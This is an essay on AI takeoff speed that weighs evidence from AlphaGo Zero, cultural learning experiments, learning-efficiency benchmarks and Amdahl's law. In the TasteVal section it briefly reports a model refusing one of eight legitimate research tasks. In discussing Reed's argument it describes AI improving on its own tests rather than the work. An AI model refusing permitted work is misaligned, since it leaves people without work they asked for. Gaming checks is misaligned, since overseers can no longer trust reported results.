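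1. A single neural network takes in the board position and produces a probability for every possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). At first both are meaningless.

2. Before each move, the program looks ahead with a tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates.

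3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. These choices (π) are usually much better than the network's first guesses, because the search has looked ahead.

4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner (z).

5. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search's choices, and its estimate moves closer to the actual result. The next search starts from the improved network and is therefore stronger.

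Within the search, each simulation picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that followed the move in earlier simulations, and U is a bonus proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search tries promising moves first but doesn't get stuck on them. Training then minimises

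(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term measures the error in predicting the winner, and the second measures how far the network's guesses are from the search's choices.

In three days the program played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day, even though the network remained better at predicting human moves.

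A program trained only to imitate human players is a weak opponent, though, so AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. Master started from human games and then improved by playing itself, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. The two programs differed in other ways too, so it's unclear how much the human games held Master back, but Zero's win shows that they weren't necessary to reach that level of play.

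Most of the human knowledge of Go was also sound. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer some new ones. It was late to understand ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost immediately.

Yudkowsky, who took the result as evidence against Hanson's view, drew the harsher conclusion that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". If that is true outside Go, accumulated knowledge would do little to prevent a sudden rise in AI ability.

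The usual reply is that Go is easier to practise than most skills. DeepMind gave the program an automatic way to score every finished game and the exact rules, which let it simulate any sequence of moves without error. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz added that nothing in Go is hidden or random, and that victory is clearly defined. He expected the method to work on chess, which has the same properties, and within two months DeepMind had used it to beat a leading chess program after about a day's training. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can work out facts about China from their own experience without hearing or reading about it. Most human knowledge must likewise be learned from others, and no amount of self-play would produce it.

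AlphaGo Zero also relied partly on accumulated culture. Although it used no human knowledge of Go strategy, its network design came from research on image recognition, and earlier Go programmers had developed its style of search.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the part of this reply that says the world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks. He asked anyone who relied on that assumption to write it down, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

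### From chimpanzees to humans

The other main piece of evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, which isn't long for evolution, and only our line has built nuclear power plants. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can't have added many genes in that time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made humans capable in many fields at once. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also do nuclear physics. A small change to an AI system might have an equally large effect.

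Hanson argued, as Yudkowsky recalls it, that humans made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate culture. On this view, individual humans aren't vastly cleverer than chimpanzees, but each generation starts with what the last one learned. AI can't repeat the gain because it already has access to human culture.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued instead that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on knowledge, and that an individual who teaches the next generation gets little benefit from it. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should find such changes early and improve their systems steadily. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano gave a reason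 why AI might develop differently from humans, then assumed that the difference would make progress smooth.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found Christiano's argument plausible but far from convincing in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He considered three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and estimated the chance that each was the main one. It might not be useful to them until they are clever enough (40 per cent), evolution might not select for it directly (45 per cent), or it might be too complex for them to acquire (15 per cent). Only the second fits Christiano's argument well.

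The first has some mathematics behind it. If people copy a skill correctly with probability q, the skill lasts on average

1 ÷ (1 − q)

rounds of copying before somebody gets it wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy that is 10 rounds, at 95 per cent it is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase how much culture a species keeps, even if every individual improves smoothly. AI could go through a similar change, because a company can copy a trained network exactly, whereas a human expert needs years to pass on a skill and never passes on all of it.

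Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid evolution's oversights. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* (1969). Developers also train systems on whatever they can measure and hope that the skills they want will follow, which puts them closer to evolution's position than Christiano allows. Still, a company that built an AI with an unexpected talent for research would notice and pursue it, which evolution could not do, so Christiano's distinction seems to hold, though less strongly.

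AI researcher Quintin Pope made an argument similar to Hanson's in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He supposed that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, and evolution takes only one small step per generation. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of the learning, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, human abilities jumped because culture began to preserve some of the huge amount of learning that had been lost at death. AI companies have no comparable loss to recover, since most of their computing power goes into training a few large models that they keep.

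Pope's account exaggerates how much of their learning other animals lose between generations. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to his essay, calls it misleading about evolutionary history, and chimpanzees do learn from their elders how to crack nuts and fish for termites. But the main point doesn't require the loss to be total. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo added that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because they had no other species to learn it from. AI systems can learn from us, and people can do whatever the systems can't yet do.

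The chimpanzee comparison is therefore weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than it first appears. Pope still thought a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, for example if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data very quickly.

### Experiments on cultural learning

Hanson's reply assumes that culture, rather than individual cleverness, explains most human success. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells some of its stories about stranded European explorers, who usually starved in places full of food. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were dying in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The two men ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely, and their intelligence did little to make up for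 that.

Such stories show how much a person can't work out in a few weeks, but not what a better learner could do with more time, and we hear less about explorers who managed well. Controlled comparisons are more informative. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. Both groups got about 68 per cent right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, asked why a large human advantage in general intelligence would be so hard to see in small children. One possible answer is that human brains mature slowly, and many of the chimpanzees were adults.

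Copying also does well in simulations. Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal* describes a tournament between computer programs that the biologist Kevin Laland helped to run. The programs could choose from 100 behaviours, each with its own payoff. A program could try something new, copy others or use a behaviour it had already learned. The winner learned almost entirely by copying. This worked because the other programs mostly used their best behaviours, so a program that copied them avoided many of the bad ones.

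Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2013) had students learn to recreate a picture with unfamiliar software and then write instructions for the next "generation". Some students received instructions from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, the least skilled student with five teachers did better than the most skilled student with one.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. Each participant had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes, then passed the last two designs to the next person. Over five generations the wheels became considerably faster, but later participants understood the physics no better than the first. When participants could also pass on a written theory, it was usually wrong or incomplete and narrowed what the next person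 tried.

The wheel had only four weights to adjust, so blind trial and error could improve it a lot, but nobody would improve a computer chip that way. These experiments show that groups can accumulate more than their members could find alone. But every participant was human, and AlphaGo Zero shows that a much better learner, with enough practice, can sometimes succeed without learning from a group.

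In another experiment, Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found that groups did worse when members could always see each other's work, because they settled on the same approach too early. Copies of an AI model already have similar ideas because they share the same training, and sharing everything they learned might likewise make their ideas even more similar.

### Why some people do better work

Practice explains less of the difference in ability between people than many people think. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2014) combined 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music and less than 1 per cent in professional work. The last figure comes from few studies, and hours of practice are hard to measure in an office.

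People may also get very different results from the same practice. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) found that one chess player had reached master level after about 3,000 hours and another after more than 23,000, which fits the commenter's finding well. By contrast, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) found that students using educational software in mathematics, science and languages improved at very similar rates, even though they started with very different levels of knowledge. But the software may have removed the difficulties that separate fast learners from slow ones, because it broke each subject into small skills and gave immediate feedback.

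The standard measure of how well a test predicts job performance is the correlation between test scores and later performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 review estimated this correlation at 0.51 for general mental ability. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had over-corrected their data, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that the test accounts for, so the revision reduced that share from 26 per cent to about 10. In their analysis, tests of job knowledge predicted performance better, with a correlation of 0.40.

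General ability and knowledge aren't really competing explanations, however. In a 1986 study of four military jobs, Schmidt, Hunter and Alice Outerbridge found that ability improved performance mainly because able people acquired more knowledge of the job. Much of that knowledge came from other people. The commenter's question separates individual learning from culture, but the two usually go together because good learners also learn more from culture.

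Comparing people within one society also hides most of what culture contributes, because everyone compared shares it. Michael Clemens and colleagues (2008) estimated that a Bolivian worker would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States as an equally productive worker earned in Bolivia. The worker would have the same ability to learn in both countries, but different equipment, organisations and shared know-how to work with. Some of the gap reflects capital and policy, which aren't culture in Henrich's sense.

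Overall, this research doesn't support the commenter's second finding. But because it is only about people, it is weak evidence for a slow takeoff. A likelihood ratio of 0.9 seems about right.

### Language models inherit the culture

Absorbing human knowledge and rebuilding it through trial and error looked more like alternatives in 2017 than they do now, because developers now combine them. A language model first learns to predict human writing. One training run covers more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, though the model also needs far more text than a person does to learn a language. Developers then use reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with Go, to build on that knowledge through trial and error.

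In 2023, people discussing a version of Pope's essay titled *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* thought language models still lacked the second stage. One of them observed that mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will know more mathematics after a month, while the language models of the time had no comparable way to keep improving. This person thought a fast takeoff might follow if somebody found one. Another participant said the system must be better at recognising good answers than at producing them, so that it can generate many attempts, keep the best and train on those.

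Mathematics and programming meet this condition, and progress there has been fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. At this stage the company rewarded correct answers and provided no worked solutions, but the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given enough attempts, models without this extra training could solve at least as many problems as models with it. For those systems, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI has since gone well beyond what people had written down, at least where a proof can be checked.

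Inherited knowledge might even make a takeoff faster. Another participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that a system that had already read the whole internet could suddenly get far more out of it once it became good enough at judging and combining the material.

### Practice in the real world

Much of what people know never gets written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

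In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses this kind of gap to argue against a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that the result would quickly be superhuman at everything else. Getting good at a task takes practice, and for most tasks AI companies have only descriptions and advice, with no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI that learned more from each example would still have no examples of these tasks to learn from. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself.

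Reed argues that simulation could replace this practice, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, only if there were a reliable way to tell success from failure. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. Success is harder to judge in business, because customers' preferences become known only when somebody offers them a product. An AI that trained against its own tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the work. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and it gives the essay its title.

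Reed is in effect defending the assumption that Yudkowsky asked people to write down. His evidence is suggestive. AI companies buy practice environments from specialist firms, and one of these firms describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a model. This would be a strange way to spend money if skills carried over easily between fields. But companies will pay for anything that improves next month's product, even if they expect a more general method later.

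The best reply is that an AI could get its practice quickly once it left the laboratory. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each spend a month in a new job. Together they gain over 800 years of working experience, and if the developer can combine what they learned, every copy has it. By comparison, a competent newcomer can usually do a new job within a year. Reed responds that researchers couldn't develop such a good learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have many customers who bring them real problems every day, so the sealed-off data centre he describes is somewhat artificial.

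The reply fails where results are slow. It may take years to find out whether a drug works or whether a company's strategy was right. Ten thousand copies can run more trials at once, but they can't make any trial finish sooner. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for medicine, management and politics, and weakest for AI research, where many experiments finish within hours or days. An AI could become far better than people at designing AI while remaining a beginner in much of the economy.

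So far, AI has done much better at proving theorems than at the open-ended office work that Epoch AI tested. Reed's view predicts this gap, but the gap could also appear shortly before a fast takeoff. It is perhaps two thirds as likely under a fast takeoff as under a slow one, so it favours a slow takeoff only slightly. The evidence would be stronger if the gap stayed wide while AI systems became much better at research.

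## Do machines find patterns from less evidence than people?

AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than any professional Go player, but it needed far more practice. It played 4.9 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

The commenter's third finding is about how much information a learner needs, regardless of how good it eventually gets. A learner might need less data to become competent from scratch, less data to pick up something new after training, or fewer experiments to get a research result. The commenter was mainly asking about research, but people often quote figures for learning from scratch, and the same system can do badly at one and well at the other.

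Suppose a language model has trained on ten trillion words, and a researcher has heard and read one billion, a generous estimate for a person. Both get the same research problem and 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researcher's best result takes the full 40 hours, and the model matches it after 17. The model is therefore 10,000 times less efficient than the researcher at learning from text, but about 2.3 times (40 ÷ 17) more efficient with experiments. The word counts are only round numbers, but Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the 2.3 figure against human experts in an October 2026 study.

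The developer also trains the model only once, however many copies it then runs. If the researcher completes 50 projects in a career, that is 20 million words of education per project. The model reaches the same figure once its copies have completed 500,000 projects between them. The amount of data the model needs still matters where there is little to train on, as with the unwritten skills that Reed discusses.

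### Learning from scratch

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. Its organisers estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child at the top of that range hears 84 million by age twelve. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current language models train on trillions of words. That is more than 10,000 times as many as the child hears.

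The BabyLM competition's main tracks limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words. In 2023 the winning model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85 per cent of the time, slightly better than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). People manage 89 per cent. More recent entrants have looked for better ways to use the same text. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the winner's designers varied which words they hid as training went on.

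Models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. A large model probably uses much of its training data to learn facts that no child knows, so the factor of 10,000 overstates how much less efficiently it learns than a child. But a twelve-year-old can also reason, make plans and hold a long conversation, all far better than any BabyLM entry can.

BabyLM entrants may go through their text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how far computing power can make up for missing data. They trained models on 200 million tokens, took strong measures against memorisation, and combined the predictions of several models. The results matched ordinary training on about five times as much data, which is a small saving compared with a 10,000-fold gap. AI companies still have good reason to pursue this approach, since the supply of internet text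 is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues.

Machines have come much closer to human efficiency in learning video games. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games needed about 38 days of play for each game. Weirui Ye and colleagues (2021) gave their program, EfficientZero, two hours per game, roughly as long as DeepMind's human tester had practised. Its median score across 26 games was slightly above the tester's. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen next and used its predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaGo Zero had used the exact rules. People still tend to get the idea of a new game within minutes.

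One possible reason is that people don't start from scratch. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders, enemies and solid ground. People's average time to finish it rose from about two minutes to about twenty. Most of the changes made much less difference to a machine learner, which had no prior expectations about these objects.

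People acquire some of those expectations in childhood. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has estimated that a four-year-old's brain has received about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model's training text contains. But children born blind learn to speak well, so most of that information can't be essential for language.

Other expectations may come from evolution, which some people argue should count as human pre-training. If so, hundreds of millions of years of animal life might offset the trillions of words a model is trained on. This argument seems only partly right. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a model with a trillion weights, so evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. It more likely gave people a good way of learning. Engineers also give a network a way of learning when they design it, and that work doesn't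 count as training data.

But if evolution does count, a person comes to a new problem already trained, and should be compared with a model that has also finished training. Machines do much better in that comparison.

### Picking up new rules

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the original test stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. The winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

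A high score on the ARC puzzles doesn't prove that a system learns efficiently, because entrants can train their systems beforehand. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' own report, warned that models did best where their training had covered similar material.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, makes practice less useful. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover what each action does and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, scores each completed level as

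score = (h ÷ a)²

where h is the number of actions that a fairly good human player needed and a is the number that the AI used. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. The maximum is 115 per cent, so a system gets only a little credit for beating people.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model worked out the rules of each game and wrote them in its own shorthand, which it then used for planning.

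The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the score to the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how similar changes had tripled an older model's score in July. But this software adds no information about the games. People remember their own reasoning without help, so the higher score is probably the fairer one to compare with theirs.

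The test counts only actions in the game, however long the system reasons between them, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. That suits the commenter's question, which is about information. A bigger limitation is that a player can usually test a guess about one of these games in a few moves, whereas a guess about a new training method may take days to test, and the result may be ambiguous.

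### Getting results from fewer experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight real, open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret to keep solutions out of future training data, but the paper includes a similar one that the study didn't use. The goal is to select the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages.

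The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back, so a model can't win just by being a better programmer. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, and thinking doesn't use chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each task without AI help, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Each model made six attempts per task. The main measure is

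compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours

where both are the hours needed to reach the same score, namely the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 of its 40 hours, the multiplier is 2.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
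| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same figure. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have not accelerated, and have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends probably differ because later experiments bring smaller gains. On average, Opus 5.5 matched the experts after about 17 hours, and more than doubling that time improved the result by only about 14 per cent. When gains shrink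 like this, slightly better judgement can save a lot of chip time without improving the final result much.

Some of the efficiency comes from extra thinking. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. A model can therefore partly replace experiments with thinking. People can do this too, but their thinking is much more expensive.

The models still made some mistakes that good experimenters avoid. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of every human submission, so any advantage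 the experts have in originality doesn't show up in a 40-hour project.

A more serious concern is that every task came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of the tasks and made the models work out their own measure of progress, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts always had the score. But researchers at AI companies often lack a good measure of progress, and the machines' advantage in that work may be smaller than 2.3 or may not exist yet.

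### Predicting results in advance

One way to run fewer experiments is to predict which ones would fail. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for looking up papers, it reached 77 per cent. On a set of ideas about language processing, the system scored 64.4 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts.

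A model might do well at this because the answers were in its training data, so Wen and colleagues tested it on 1,585 pairs published after that data ended. They also checked that it wasn't relying on superficial clues, such as how complicated an idea sounded. Their strictest test used unpublished ideas, some of them from an AI system, and accuracy was 63.6 per cent. This is probably the best guide to how useful the system would be. A laboratory that tested only the idea the system ranked higher in each pair would choose the better one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, which is a real but modest improvement.

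The system also needed thousands of past results to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 11,488 pairs, where a small model with special training scored 77.1 per cent and GPT-5 without it scored 61.1 per cent. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from experience in a particular field, as it does for people.

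In the natural sciences, neither people nor machines do well. Scale Labs' *SciPredict* uses 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from studies published after March 2025. *SciPredict* reports that models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly and human experts about 20 per cent. Models trained after March 2025 may have seen the studies, so a much higher score from a newer model would need checking.

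TasteVal's secret tasks avoid this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They compared the models with a naive guess that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than the three-month doubling.

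Anthropic ran a slightly different test, comparing models' choices between AI safety proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. But the experts' choices in the study by Wen and colleagues matched the actual results no more often than chance, so disagreeing with experts isn't always a bad sign.

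### How large an advantage would matter

The commenter didn't know how much more efficient computers would have to be, but a rough estimate follows from the definition of a fast takeoff as years of progress in months. Suppose ten years of AI research consisted entirely of experiments. A machine 2.3 times as efficient would finish in a little over four years, and one ten times as efficient would finish in one. In practice experiments take up only part of the time, so the other work would have to speed up too. A roughly tenfold advantage therefore looks like the least that would matter much by itself.

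Companies can also run more experiments by buying more chips. OpenAI said its computing power roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate a single 2.3-fold gain equals about nine months of chip purchases. That gain would speed up research noticeably, but AI companies have had gains of that size before without a takeoff.

The multiplier's future growth matters more than its current level. If it keeps doubling every three months, it will go from 2.3 to 10 in a little over six months. At the earlier rate, that would take about two and a half years. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone kept AI progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It also assumes that models are improving just as quickly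 at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

The present results are perhaps one and a half times as likely if the takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, would also expect machines to pass experts on well-defined research tasks at some point, and the steady trend in final scores fits his view. The three-month doubling is harder to explain if the takeoff will be slow, but it is based on less than a year of data. A multiplier of ten by mid-2027, on tasks without a ready-made score, would be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff.

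## How much of research time is human thinking?

The commenter's fourth finding was that slow human thought takes up about 90 per cent of the time in important research, making it a serious bottleneck. A machine that thinks faster can shorten only the thinking, and still has to wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive and programs to finish running.

### The ceiling on faster thinking

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only to the extent that the part takes up time. Suppose thinking takes a share p of a project's time and everything else takes the remaining 1 − p. If thinking becomes s times as fast, its share shrinks to p ÷ s, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

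1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

which researchers call Amdahl's law. With unlimited thinking speed, p ÷ s falls to zero and the factor reaches its ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes half of a project's time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed alone can make it more than twice as fast. At the commenter's figure of 90 per cent, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and the limit is ten times. Fitting ten years of research into a month requires a 120-fold speed-up, which faster thinking alone could achieve only if thinking took more than 99 per cent of the time.

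Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science in general. If AI did 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole would get done only about 65 per cent faster. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, because it assumes the bottlenecks stay as they are.

### Changing the plan

A researcher who thinks faster can change the plan to use more thinking and fewer experiments. For example, a 100-week project might consist of 50 weeks of thinking and ten experiments that take five weeks each. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast and changes nothing else finishes in 55 weeks. But if the researcher does three times as much thinking, which takes 15 weeks, and works out that three experiments would be enough, the project takes 30 weeks. That is 3.3 times as fast as the original, while Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2 if the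 plan stays the same.

There is some evidence that this happens, since AI models in TasteVal needed less chip time when they reasoned for longer. Researchers can also run experiments side by side if none depends on another's result, or build a simulator that replaces some of them. But if three experiments are unavoidable and each depends on the one before, they will still take those 15 weeks, however clever the researcher is.

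Economists have a more general version of the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers research in which AI has taken over a share α of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while L people do the rest. The most research this arrangement can produce is

L × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. (The formula holds for σ below 1.) At σ = 0 one task can't make up for another at all, and the result is L ÷ (1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling again. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, people can then produce ten times as much as they could alone. At σ = 0.5 they can produce a hundred times as much. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside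 the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them. Knowing that people spend 90 per cent of their time thinking would therefore leave a large part of the question open.

Amdahl's law can also overstate the speedup from faster thinking. Scientists often plan the next experiment while the current one is running, and thinking faster during that time doesn't shorten the project. The speedup depends on the share of a project's calendar time when nothing can proceed until somebody finishes thinking. AI can also create new delays. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, describes AI as moving every project forward by one step and adding a new bottleneck there. For example, if an AI assistant drafts ten analyses in a day, the researcher still has to check all ten.

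### What time-use surveys measure

Most of the evidence on how scientists spend their time comes from their own reports. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) presents a nationally representative survey of research-active professors at about 150 of the largest American universities and colleges. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), the average professor reports spending 18.5 hours a week on research and 7.5 on administration. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) gives a similar figure of 19.5 hours a week on research for a sample of 2,640 professors.

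These are professors' forecasts of their average week over the next five years, and people may expect to do more research than they manage. A bigger problem is that "research" doesn't separate thinking from other work. A related survey, in *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020), gave planning experiments, collecting data, analysing it and writing as examples of research. Someone who spends an afternoon on a hard theoretical problem and someone who spends it feeding samples into a machine would both report an afternoon of research.

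The surveys do show that professors have few hours for research. A week has 168 hours, so a machine that thought no faster than a professor, but never slept or taught, could do research for about nine times as many hours. This probably exaggerates the gain, since students and technicians keep projects going while the professor is busy. Still, some of the delay that looks like slow thinking comes from a shortage of working hours, and Amdahl's law counts time saved either by thinking faster or by working more hours.

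Figures for particular groups are also imprecise. *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) collects estimates for physicists from other publications, in which graduate students and postdoctoral researchers spend 70 to 90 per cent of their time on research and established professors spend 30 to 60 per cent. Researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, often spend 50 to 80 per cent of their time running experiments, analysing data and preparing publications, but this figure again combines thinking with other work.

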